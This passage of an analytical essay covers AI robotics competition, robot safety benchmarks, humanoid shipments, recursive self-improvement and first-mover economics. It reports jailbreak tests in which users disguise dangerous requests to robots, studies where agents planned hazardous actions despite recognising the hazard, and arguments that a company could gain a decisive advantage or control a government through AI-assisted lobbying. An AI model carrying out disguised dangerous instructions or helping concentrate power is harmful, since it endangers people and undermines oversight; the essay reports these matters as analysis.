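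But the trial was a proof of concept, and Google did not disclose how many attempts it included, how long they took or how fast the line was running, as 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) points out. A 96% success rate could mean 24 successes in 25 attempts or 960 in 1,000, and the larger trial would give a far more reliable estimate. The definition of success also matters. If 96% were the rate for single brackets, a tray of ten would be completely right only about two times in three.

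Kanishka Rao, a director at Google DeepMind, said that closing the last 4% would be difficult, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*, which relays a report by Ars Technica. Parada added that developers have to choose between the highest accuracy at particular jobs and the ability to do many different jobs. Factories mostly need accuracy. An ordinary industrial robot already repeats one movement almost without error, so a general-purpose robot has to prove useful for jobs that vary too much for a fixed program, where it is still less reliable.

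### Can a robot refuse a dangerous instruction?

Unlike a chatbot, a robot that follows a harmful instruction may physically injure someone, and in Google's system the planning model is supposed to prevent this. Google introduced the ASIMOV-Agentic benchmark with Gemini Robotics 2 to test whether the planning model refuses unsafe tool calls (requests that pass between the planning model and the vision-language-action model), recognizes in advance that a task is impossible, and asks a person for help when it is unsure. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that the planning model also stopped a humanoid when a person came near and resumed work only once the area was clear.

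A second benchmark, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, came out with Gemini Robotics 2.5 and tests whether a user can trick a robot by disguising a dangerous request as an ordinary one. Infobae and 凤凰网 both report that Gemini 4 Argon, a general model that Google now uses to supervise the robot's decisions, resisted 99.5% of the prompts, against 82% for Gemini Robotics ER 2. UA.News instead reports 98.8% and 73.5%, on a set of 1,500 prompts. On a set that size, Argon's two reported rates would mean about eight dangerous actions or about 18. All four percentages come from Google, and no outsider has verified them.

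The score is also for Argon, not Gemini Robotics 2.5, so a robot maker that paired 2.5 with another planning model could not rely on it. Google reports that 2.5 completed tasks safely 33% more often near obstacles and 43% more often near people because of a method that reviews the robot's reasoning while it acts.

Researchers outside Google have found much worse results, though with older models. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reviews several of their tests. In SafeAgentBench, Yin and colleagues (2024) gave AI agents 750 tasks in a simulated household, 450 of them hazardous, and the agents refused only 5–10% of the hazardous instructions. Liu and colleagues (2025) found that some models recognised a hazard in a picture and then planned the dangerous action anyway. Lu and colleagues (2025) found that prompting agents to reason about safety made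 them safer, but they completed fewer tasks.

Nearly all of these tests took place in household simulators. Gemini 4 Argon is much newer than the models tested and would probably do better, but its 99.5% score came from a benchmark that Google wrote.

### Supplying the model or building the whole robot

Parada told The Next Web that Google wants to build "the intelligence layer that can be used by every robot" (*Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*). This resembles Google's approach with Android, which runs on phones from many manufacturers. Apptronik, Germany's Agile Robots and Boston Dynamics, which Google owned until 2017, already have access to Gemini Robotics 2.5.

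Tesla and the California start-up Figure AI each develop both the robot and the software that controls it. Tesla is relying on its experience in mass-producing cars to build its humanoid, Optimus. Boston Dynamics builds its own humanoid, Atlas, which its parent company, Hyundai, can manufacture, but it also works with Google's AI models.

A supplier like Google can learn from many kinds of robot at once. Gemini Robotics uses a technique called motion transfer, which lets a skill learned on one body carry over to another, so each new partner could make the model better for all the others. Google also avoids the cost of factories. But it depends on its partners, who decide which jobs the robots do and can replace Google's model with another. Gemini Robotics 2.5 runs on cloud servers, so each command travels over a network and the robot reacts later than it would with a model on board.

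A company that makes the whole robot can design the hand and the control model together and collect data from every machine it sells. It can also concentrate on a few jobs in its own factories, which is the easier side of the choice Parada described between accuracy and range. But its model learns mainly from one kind of body, and if that body is poorly designed, the company has to replace it and perhaps much of the data.

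No independent test compares Google's control model with those of Tesla, Figure and AgiBot on the same tasks. Google has published success rates for many tasks, including poor ones, which is a reason to trust its figures more than any company's polished video but doesn't prove that its model is the best. The success of Anthropic's Fable 5.2 in a simulated robot test suggests that general-purpose language models may also be serious competitors. Google has an advantage here because its robotics team can use the company's own frontier models. Gemini 4 Argon created thousands of simulations from real scenes for the development of Gemini Robotics 2.5 and helped find out why tasks had failed.

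### Production targets and robots shipped

Announcements about robots often concern factories that do not exist yet. Korea JoongAng Daily's *With Chinese humanoid robots banned from U.S., can Atlas chart a path* reports that Hyundai plans to be able to make 30,000 robots a year in the United States by 2028, and that Tesla is converting its Model S and Model X production lines in Fremont, California, to make Optimus robots. These plans describe capacity and do not show how many robots either company will build or how many robots customers will want.

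American companies have shipped few humanoid robots. Makers shipped around 15,000 worldwide in 2025, according to estimates by the research firm Omdia cited in CBS News' *Humanoid robot imports banned as U.S. targets Chinese products*. The Chinese companies AgiBot and Unitree each shipped more than 5,000, while Tesla and Figure each shipped a few hundred or fewer.

The research firm Smart Analytics Global estimates that makers shipped about 19,100 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, 272% more than a year earlier, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026). AgiBot shipped about 8,400 of them, or 44%. Unitree was second with about 5,900, according to TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026). Chinese companies shipped more than 97% of the total, so all other makers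 together shipped fewer than 600.

Counterpoint Research, a rival firm, counts over 22,000 humanoids shipped in the same period, including around 9,700 from AgiBot and over 7,000 from Unitree, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1 led by Agibot* (2026). The two firms' totals differ by about 15%, perhaps because they define a humanoid or a shipment differently. Both rank AgiBot first and Unitree second, and their figures for AgiBot's share are within about a percentage point of each other.

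A headline from October 2026 gave a figure of 20,000 Optimus robots a week. One week at that rate would exceed Smart Analytics Global's six-month count for the whole industry, and a full year would produce more than a million robots. The same firm expects all makers together to ship around 60,000 humanoids in 2026 and half a million in 2030, according to GDN Online. Even 60,000 would require the industry to ship more than twice as many robots in the second half of the year as in the first. The headline figure can therefore only be an ambition for some later year, not Tesla's current output.

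### Chinese parts and the American import ban

Humanoids and electric cars both need motors, batteries and sensors, which Chinese companies already make in enormous numbers. MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, argues in *Embodied AI* that the country's strength in electric cars and industrial robots gives its humanoid makers an edge. More than 140 Chinese companies now make humanoids, and their suppliers are multiplying too (Liu, 2026, *China’s humanoid robots have been taking over the global market*). A start-up there can buy a joint from a nearby supplier, test it and ask for a better one, which is faster than developing its own.

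American companies rely on this hardware as well. In June 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia presented a reference design that other developers can build on, and it uses the body of a Unitree robot. Chinese humanoid makers in turn still depend on Nvidia's AI chips and software, according to MERICS, although they are quickly replacing foreign hardware in the rest of the robot.

On 28 July 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates communications equipment in the United States, banned imports of new foreign-made humanoids and four-legged robots. The FCC warned that hostile actors could use the robots' data to spy on Americans or "remotely commandeer the robots". It also said that relying on foreign production left American supply chains open to disruption. The Pentagon had recently put Unitree on a list of companies it links to the Chinese military.

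The ban is narrower than most headlines implied. According to Korea JoongAng Daily, it applies to new models, so importers can continue to sell those the FCC has already cleared, although the commission can withdraw that clearance. The FCC can also approve individual exceptions, according to Semafor's *US bans import of new Chinese robots*. Press reports describe the order as covering complete robots, so an American maker could apparently still use Chinese motors and gears in its own machines. But analysts told Korea JoongAng Daily that companies would need American sources of core components to benefit fully from the government's security concerns.

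The United States was the largest foreign market for Chinese humanoids in 2025, so the ban hurts their makers somewhat. But Lian Jye Su, an analyst at Omdia, told Liu that he expected the overall effect to be "minimal", given the long-standing tensions between the two countries. He said Chinese makers had been realistic about their chances in the American market, and many see Europe as their main destination. Kangyuxiao Li of the research firm Morningstar thinks the ban protects American developers from price competition but will not slow China much, because China has a large manufacturing base and can export elsewhere. Both judgements seem sound for the next year or two. The ban may matter more later, as the models that Americans can still buy become outdated.

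American robot makers had lobbied for action for months, according to Semafor. The ban gives them time, but it does not give them suppliers or make their robots cheaper, and companies outside the United States can still buy whichever robot is best for the price.

### Which company's robots do the most useful work?

Many of the humanoids shipped do no productive work. Unitree's strongest market is research and education, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026*. Universities buy its G1 robot to experiment with it. Semafor reports that Americans use Chinese robots almost solely for research and entertainment. Worldwide, however, industrial and commercial customers took more than 70% of shipments in the first half of 2026, up from about 50% a year earlier. That would be more than 13,000 robots, but commercial use can include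 greeting visitors in a shop, and a factory may buy a robot only to test it.

AgiBot has the best claim to be ahead in useful work. Counterpoint Research reports that groups of its G2 robots are on production lines for consumer electronics and car parts, through partnerships with the manufacturers Longcheer and Joyson. But there is no measure of what those robots achieve, such as how many parts they handle in an hour, how often a person has to step in, or whether they cost less than the workers they replace. Google and Apptronik have a success rate for their robots at Mercedes-Benz, but it is not known how much work that rate covers.

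On this evidence, AgiBot clearly leads in volume and probably in useful work, while Google has the strongest public evidence of a lead in control models. Tesla leads in none of the three so far. AgiBot could also catch up in control models, because thousands of robots in factories can supply the recordings of real work that every developer lacks, if its customers agree to share them. Google would need its partners to build far more robots to collect data on that scale.

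## Could a small lead grow into a lasting one?

Leads among the top AI developers have usually lasted weeks or months. A lead could last much longer if the leader's AI sped up its research, or its robots sped up its factories, and rivals could not copy the improvements quickly enough to catch up. By November 2026 there was some evidence that research at Anthropic had become about twice as fast, but public rankings did not show the company moving further ahead of its rivals.

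### The case for a decisive lead

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described the most extreme outcome, a decisive strategic advantage, in which one project's lead is large enough to override all rivals, whether or not it ever does so. In the scenario most people associate with Bostrom, a single project builds an AI that improves itself so quickly that rivals can no longer catch up by the time they react. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Kokotajlo summarises the usual objection that sudden jumps in technology are very rare and that one project is unlikely to produce more innovations than the rest of the world combined.

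Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, argued that a project could gain a decisive advantage even without a sudden jump. He assumed, following the AI researcher Paul Christiano, that AI would bring something like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. On that assumption, he saw at least a 30% chance that some AI project would be able to gain such an advantage. His argument depends on five claims.

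The best warships of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, when iron-hulled steamships appeared. Kokotajlo thinks that several times in the past 300 years, one country could have conquered the whole world as it was 30 years earlier, so a 30-year lead would have been decisive. But the conquering country in his example has already built its ships and aircraft, while a company with 30 years' worth of new designs would still have to manufacture something from them.

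If progress becomes 10 times faster, he continued, a lead of three years should be worth what 30 years used to be. If it becomes 100 times faster, a lead of about four months should be worth as much. This reasoning holds only if everything that matters speeds up equally. AI might produce new designs 100 times faster while the growth of mines, power stations and armies speeds up far less.

Leaks and spying could also erode a lead. Kokotajlo expected these to increase only slightly, because the same kinds of people would still work in the same kinds of institutions. He pointed out that the Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build its first atomic bomb. However, the Soviet Union also needed uranium and large industrial plants, while a thief can obtain an AI model by copying the file that contains its parameters.

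The leader might have to stop selling its discoveries to keep them private. In 2019, Kokotajlo thought it could live on money from investors or a parent company for about five years. DeepMind was then living on such funding, costing Google's parent roughly a billion dollars a year. This is less plausible now. If Anthropic stopped selling Claude, it would soon struggle to pay for the computing power it has committed to buy. Google and Meta could go longer without selling their discoveries because they have other businesses.

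Finally, Kokotajlo argued that the leader's advantage would grow by itself, because the project with the most private discoveries would do the fastest research and so add to them fastest. He later wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, "My original argument was wrong." He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. When two identical cars enter a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them increases as they accelerate, but they remain three seconds apart. Public discoveries also help every company at once. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public sources, its lead grows slightly when measured in ideas but shrinks dramatically when measured in time.

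Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing 30% of the world's strategically important research at the start of a period of rapid progress would probably gain a decisive advantage. Christiano accepted that a major country could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that a company would not need to fight a government if it could gain control of one, for example through AI-assisted lobbying.

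### How AI could speed up AI research

Kokotajlo's simple model left out the possibility that better AI makes research itself faster. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, analyse that loop, which has three steps:

1. Researchers find a better algorithm, such as a training method that needs fewer calculations.
2. The developer uses it to train a more capable model on the same chips.
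3. The new model helps to find the next improvement, and the cycle starts again.

Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, by a factor of 700. Andrej Karpathy built a small version of the loop before he joined Anthropic, and according to Alberto, Karpathy's AI agents made his code about 10% more efficient without supervision.

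People use "recursive self-improvement" for versions of this loop that differ greatly in strength. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, notes that Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk apply it to any process in which models help build better models. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic reserve it for a process that runs without people. Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term and ask whether acceleration is self-sustaining, meaning that AI progress keeps getting faster even if the developer adds no more staff or chips.

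They answer this with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. Acceleration in algorithms sustains itself if:

*direct effect of better algorithms on the rate of discovery + (effect of algorithms on capability × effect of capability on the rate of discovery) > 1*

The direct effect of better algorithms on the rate of discovery is usually well below 1, because researchers find the easiest improvements first. Economists have measured this pattern in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. Suppose the direct effect is 0.4, 1% better algorithms make a model 0.5% more capable, and a 1% more capable model raises the rate of discovery by 0.8%. The total effect is then 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8. Algorithms keep improving, but their percentage growth rate falls unless the company adds people or chips. If the effect of a more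 capable model rose from 0.8 to 1.4, the total would be 1.1 and the growth rate would keep rising.

These effects can change as the loop runs, because another input may become scarce. AI agents may write excellent code but choose poor research questions, so the company still has to wait for its best people. Experiments also need chips. In 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power for experiments and 10% for the final training of released models, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If a company has ten times as many ideas but the same number of chips, most of the ideas will have to wait. A shortage of good data, or of chips to run the AI researchers, would cause similar delays.

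AI may also be much better at improving some parts of the process than others. Suppose that training consists of two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient. The total computing power needed falls by only 45%. Even if that process needed no computing power, the total would fall by half, and any further reduction would have to come from improving the other process. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows again.

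AI might also become excellent at tasks whose answers can be checked quickly, including optimising algorithms, without getting much better at the work that is harder to check, which is what most customers pay for. A company could then have a rapidly growing lead in AI research but only a small lead in the wider economy.

### Has the loop started?

Anthropic publishes some of the most detailed figures on how much AI contributes to AI research. In September 2026 it announced that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, Claude leads a task when it can do most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90% of the work, Claude either leads or does large parts of the task under close direction. Anthropic found no area in which Claude worked fully autonomously.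 About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any given time on the company's most-used internal platform.

To produce the figure, Anthropic sorted about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and messages from July into categories, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then investigated how staff had done the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation. Anthropic relied on its own product to judge how much that product contributes. The index also measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. A team that hands a quarter of its tasks to AI but spends the saved time checking the results gains very little speed.

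Supervision takes up a growing share of the time people spend working with AI. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports an Anthropic study in which setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% the following spring. AI agents in the study spent around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. The Decoder reports that human review of code had become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

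People would need to supervise AI less if they could trust it to choose the next step. Anthropic tested this at difficult points in real research sessions by comparing Claude's choices with a human researcher's. Claude's choice matched the researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. That is a large gain in five months, but a project involves many such choices, and a poor one early on can waste weeks of computing.

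Estimates of the overall speed-up vary widely. In April 2026, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research responded to a claim that a new model had made Anthropic's employees four times as productive. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a best guess of about 1.55 times, with low confidence. In July, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors added eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He concluded that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Some of his colleagues disagreed with this conclusion, which assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old.

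Anthropic was more cautious, saying in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Outsiders had reasons to be wary of the company's assessments. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that its staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of the sample size and the way the questions were framed. METR also criticised the company for overlooking the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it.

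A newer estimate is higher. On 5 November METR published an independent assessment of Anthropic, concluding that progress there had about doubled, according to the website Globaia. METR measured progress on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Its figure is higher than the one Anthropic published with Claude Haiku 5.5, mainly because METR included newer models that the company had not released. This is stronger evidence than a survey of employees because it is based on the models themselves. But METR warned that the public has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities before METR had reached conclusions.

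A doubling would not prove that the loop sustains itself, since Anthropic has also been adding chips. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that acceleration becomes self-sustaining if each additional ECI point makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They put the gain since the launch of coding agents at roughly 9% per point. That estimate relies on reports of how much AI helps engineers, so it will be too high if those reports are inflated, as Redwood Research believes one of them is. But Cunningham and colleagues see ample evidence that the effect has been growing, and they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

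Experts have not agreed on an answer. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes a July 2025 workshop where some participants thought automated research might accelerate progress dramatically, while others saw it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had expected AI that builds itself by the end of 2028 but now considers 2027 more likely, according to Vlădescu's *Inteligența artificială își face urmași. Cât contribuie AI la construcția noilor variante* (2026). Clark knows more than most outsiders about what Anthropic's unreleased models can do, but his company benefits when investors believe such forecasts.

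### What a doubling would do to a two-month lead

Suppose two developers each gain 15 ECI points a year, close to the recent pace at the frontier, and one is two months ahead, a lead of 2.5 points. If the leader then doubles its speed for a year, how much its lead grows depends on what the follower manages to copy.

| What the follower does | Leader's gain in the year | Follower's gain | Lead at the end, in points | Lead at the end, in months |
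|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies nothing | 30 | 15 | 17.5 | 14 |
| Copies everything two months later | 30 | 27.5 | 5 | 2 |
| Gets 90% of the speed-up immediately | 30 | 28.5 | 4 | 1.7 |

The last column gives the time the follower would need to reach the leader's current score at its own new speed. If the follower copies nothing, it ends the year 17.5 points and more than a year behind. That gap is nearly as large as the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which OpenAI released 14 months later. If the follower copies everything with a two-month delay, the lead doubles in points but does not grow in months, as with Kokotajlo's two cars. The final row adds the wind from his analogy, where the lead still grows from 2.5 to 4 points but shrinks in months.

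It is not obvious whether a lead measured in points or in months matters more. A reader suggested to Kokotajlo that a decisive advantage might depend on the lead in ideas, and he agreed that this could be right. If progress becomes fast enough, systems built even two months apart could be very different. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models an 18-month period from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Because better models speed up the research, the first half of the progress takes about 15 months and the second half only three.

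Under Gan's equations, a rival following the same path two months later would initially trail by about 3% of the total distance, but would have covered only about 60% of it when the leader finished. Gan chose the figures to illustrate a scenario, not to predict one. Still, they show that Kokotajlo's correction is only partly reassuring, because a rival that stays just two months behind can still face a much more capable opponent for those two months. Whether the leader could do anything decisive in that time would depend on how quickly it could put the new system to use.

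### How rivals catch up

A follower can learn from a leader's model through distillation, which means sending the model many questions and training its own model to give similar answers. This can be much cheaper than working out how to produce such answers from scratch. A leader can make distillation harder by hiding the model's reasoning, limiting how many requests each customer may send and closing suspicious accounts, but it cannot prevent distillation entirely while selling answers to millions of people. It could close off this route by keeping its best system inside the company and using it only for research. A follower also learns little from the answers about how the leader trained the model, and if it depends on distillation, it has to wait for the leader's next release.

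Published research spreads methods among developers. In Gan's model, if every developer published its findings immediately, no developer could get ahead. Real companies keep some research private and publish the rest after a delay, so publication normally shortens a lead without removing it. This effect is greatest when most progress comes from discoveries made outside the leading company.

Researchers who change employers take unpublished knowledge with them, including what failed, which can save a rival months of experiments. Less knowledge could spread this way if AI agents did most of the research, because a departing employee might understand only a small part of what thousands of agents had tried. But more could spread for a time if a few people knew how the whole automated system worked.

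Even if the leader sold nothing, a rival could benefit by stealing the parameters of an internal model. The rival would have a working AI researcher at once, though it would need enough chips to run it. The stolen model would also soon fall behind unless the rival could improve it as fast as the leader improved its own. If the leader gained 30 ECI points a year, an unimproved copy would be 2.5 points behind after a month.

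Computing power is much harder to copy than knowledge, because a rival can learn a method in an afternoon but may wait years for a data centre. However, extra chips do not speed up research in proportion. Gan assumes that a company needs four times as much research computing power to double its pace. In his 18-month scenario, a developer that put half as much computing power into research would finish after about 22 months. A leader could therefore extend its lead through hardware alone, even if it kept no secrets, but only if it had far more chips than anyone else.

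Experience so far suggests that followers can catch up. Alberto recalls that in April 2023 Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". In March 2026, according to Stanford HAI (2026), Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 25 points of one another on LMArena, a gap at which people would prefer the leader's answer only about 54% of the time. Google's recovery in the autumn and the short lag of open-weight models are further evidence of this.

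It is too early to call Anthropic's prediction wrong, because it was about the models that follow those of 2025 and 2026. None of these recoveries happened while only one developer had a fully automated research staff, and the pattern might not hold in that case. Still, the record suggests that rivals would copy at least part of a speed-up. They also have their own coding agents, so a developer that doubled its pace would probably not be the only one to speed up. If Anthropic did speed up, its public lead in November may have been small because rivals sped up too, or because the gains had so far gone mainly into unreleased models.

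### Robots that build robots

Research produces designs and software, but someone still has to make physical things from them. AI could speed up this work through a separate loop in which robots build more robots, along with machine tools, power stations and factories, and the new robots help build the next ones. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar set out this idea in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025).

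In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill divide the process into three phases. AI first tells human workers what to build and how. Autonomous machines then take over and can reproduce themselves without human labour. In the last and most speculative phase, factories assemble products with atomic precision. They argue that the case for a self-improving loop is stronger in physical industry than in software. One reason to agree is that building a second robot factory is no harder than building the first, whereas research breakthroughs often get harder to find.

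It is uncertain how fast the loop could run. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses standard data on American industry to estimate that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. Davidson and MacAskill even discuss doubling times of a week. Binder's figure is easier to connect with existing factories, but it assumes that machines already do all the work and does not include the time needed to reach that point.

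Makers may ship around 60,000 humanoid robots in 2026. If annual output doubled every year from there, it would pass a billion after about 14 years. If it tripled every year, it would do so after about nine. An industry that only doubled its output would by then be making about 31 million robots a year, one thirty-eighth as many.

If two companies both double their robot output every year and one starts a year earlier, that company will always make twice as many robots as the other, even as the absolute gap becomes enormous. In manufacturing, a higher growth rate matters more than a head start. A company that triples its output each year will overtake one that doubles it, even after starting a year or two late.

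A production lead may be harder to copy than a research lead, because rivals would have to build factories. But if the leading company sells general-purpose robots, rivals can use them as labour to build those factories. The company could refuse to sell its robots, but it would lose the revenue that pays for its expansion.

No such loop is running yet. Humanoid shipments rose by 272% in the year to mid-2026, but the industry was very small and people still did most of the work. Smart Analytics Global's forecast of half a million humanoids in 2030 implies growth of about 70% a year from 2026. At that rate, output would take 18 years to reach a billion.

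The slowest part of the supply chain would also limit growth. A billion robots weighing 70 kilograms each would contain 70 million tonnes of material, including the metals in their motors and batteries. At an average of 500 watts each, they would use 500 gigawatts, the output of about 500 large nuclear reactors. Robots could eventually help to open the mines and build the power stations. But miners use up the best ore deposits first, leaving poorer ones, and a new power line may need years of permits however quickly robots can build it. Davidson and MacAskill also discuss natural resources as a limit on growth.

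Parts, especially chips, are a more immediate obstacle. Robots that could assemble other robots but not make their chips would soon run out of chips. To reproduce themselves completely, robots would also need to run chip factories, which are among the most complicated factories in the world and depend on specialised machines from many suppliers.

Today's robots are also not dexterous enough. At Mercedes-Benz, Google's control model placed brackets correctly 96% of the time. At that rate per step, a robot building machines that each took 100 steps would finish fewer than two in 100 without a mistake. At 99.9% per step, it would finish about 90. A well-run factory detects and corrects mistakes, so the real results would be better, but every correction takes time and may need a person. Fitting the small joints of a robotic hand is also far more delicate than putting a bracket in a tray.

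AI could keep advancing for a time without capable robots. It could improve software, design better machines and tell human workers how to build them, as in Davidson and MacAskill's first phase. Companies could hire electricians and builders in place of the office workers they no longer needed, although training them would take time. Progress would slow once it was limited by the supply of skilled workers or the number of data centres they could build. The research loop would also slow, because its experiments run on chips that people have to make.

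A country that trailed in AI models could therefore lead in what it built with them. Davidson and MacAskill ask whether authoritarian governments could lose the race to AGI but still achieve industrial dominance, because they may have a structural advantage in growing industry quickly. China already has the suppliers and makes nearly all the world's humanoid robots, and its best open-weight models are only a few months behind the American leaders. To keep its lead, an American developer that reached AGI first would have to use it to build factories before Chinese companies had a comparable model to run in theirs.

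## How much would the first company earn, and who else would gain?

The first developer to reach AGI could charge a high price for it until a rival offered something similar. After that, most of the benefit would go to its customers. Its country would gain mainly if many businesses there used the technology. The developer's profit, its customers' productivity and its country's growth are therefore separate gains, and a large profit for the developer can mean a smaller gain for its customers.

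Suppose a new model can do work for which people charge $50 an hour, and running it costs the developer $2 an hour. While no rival has such a model, the developer can charge $40. On a billion hours of work, the developer makes $38 billion and its customers save $10 billion. Once rivals catch up, competition may push the price down to $3. The developers would then share $1 billion and the customers would save $47 billion. The combined gain to developers and customers is $48 billion either way. The people who used to do the work lose income in both cases, unless they find other jobs that pay as well. The price could stay high even after rivals had a good enough model, if they had too few chips to serve everyone who wanted it.

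### What the leading developers earn now

Most published figures are for annualized revenue, or "run rate", which projects a year's revenue from a short recent period. Ehsan (2026) explains in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* that Anthropic multiplies its usage fees for the past 28 days by 13 and adds 12 times its monthly subscription fees. One busy month can raise the figure sharply. The investment firm InterCapital (2026) collected Anthropic's earlier run rates. For OpenAI, which is still private, the figures come mainly from unnamed people quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026).

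| Company and period | Revenue | How reliable the figure is |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, end of 2024 | $1 billion, annualized | Collected by InterCapital |
| Anthropic, late May 2026 | $47 billion, annualized | Collected by InterCapital |
| Anthropic, 31 October 2026 | $81 billion, annualized | Anthropic's filing, not independently verified |
| Anthropic, July–September 2026 | $17 billion, actual | Anthropic's filing, standard accounting |
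| OpenAI, July–September 2026 | $10 billion, actual | One unnamed source, unconfirmed |
| OpenAI, end of November 2026 | $50 billion, annualized | Unnamed sources, unconfirmed |

The two companies also calculate revenue differently, so the comparison is rough. In September, Axios cited unnamed sources who put OpenAI's run rate near $70 billion. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, later said it was close to $50 billion at the end of that month, so the higher figure was probably wrong.

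Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI makes much profit yet. Anthropic had an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter was $10.9 billion, according to a report relayed in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). Anthropic's net loss of $104 billion over nine months, reported in Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026), is mostly an accounting effect. Notes that investors could exchange for Anthropic shares rose in value as the company did, and accounting rules count that increase as a loss.

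Investors are paying for profits they expect later. At its listing price of $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion. That month, Alphabet was valued at 13 times its yearly profit and Amazon at 38 times. At a multiple of 20, Anthropic would have to earn $75 billion a year to justify its price. By its own adjusted measure, it made about $2.5 billion in the third quarter, a rate of $10 billion a year.

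Anthropic's suppliers and shareholders have so far gained more than the company itself. Amazon recorded a pre-tax gain of $53.4 billion in the second quarter, mostly from its stake in Anthropic. A company that sells chips to every developer profits from the competition whichever developer wins. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that Nvidia, TSMC, Broadcom and other chip companies also bought shares in a private sale alongside Anthropic's listing.

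### Where a first-mover advantage could come from

A first-mover advantage is a benefit that a company keeps from being first, even after rivals have caught up technically. Montgomery and Lieberman (1988), in *First Movers Advantages*, reviewed the research on pioneering companies and identified three main sources: staying ahead through what the pioneer learns, buying scarce inputs before others do, and attracting customers who would later find it difficult or expensive to leave. Lieberman's encyclopedia entry *first mover advantage* adds a fourth, network effects, which make a product more useful to each customer as more people use it.

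Latecomers have advantages too. They can build on the pioneer's research without paying for it, wait to see what customers want, and enter with newer technology that the pioneer is slow to adopt. Early studies probably overstated how often pioneers win. *First to Market, First to Fail?* points out that two of the main data sets came from surveys of surviving companies, which leave out every pioneer that failed.

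Developers learn from each model they build, but the models become outdated quickly. Models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to OnlyCFO's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026). An ordinary software company can sell a finished program for years, while Anthropic has to keep paying to develop new models. In the first half of 2026, it spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and $2.4 billion on serving its customers, according to Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026).

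Some rivals also train their models on answers from Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its rules, and Mint says these customers probably included such rivals. That share would be roughly $2 billion over nine months, though rivals will have paid only part of it. Anthropic makes some money from being copied, but much less than a lasting technical lead would be worth.

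The scarce inputs in AI are chips, electricity and experienced researchers. Anthropic has secured computing power through long contracts, which may leave less for newcomers. Lieberman writes that buying up resources early seldom gives a company a large advantage in practice. Anthropic's contracts illustrate one reason, since the company owes much of their cost whether or not it needs the capacity, while many of its customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. A company that signs later may also get better chips for the same money.

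Large fixed costs are a stronger barrier to newcomers. If developing a model costs $5 billion, that comes to $50 per customer for a company with 100 million customers and $5 for one with a billion. This helps the largest developers compete against small ones but does little to protect them from each other.

### How easily do customers switch?

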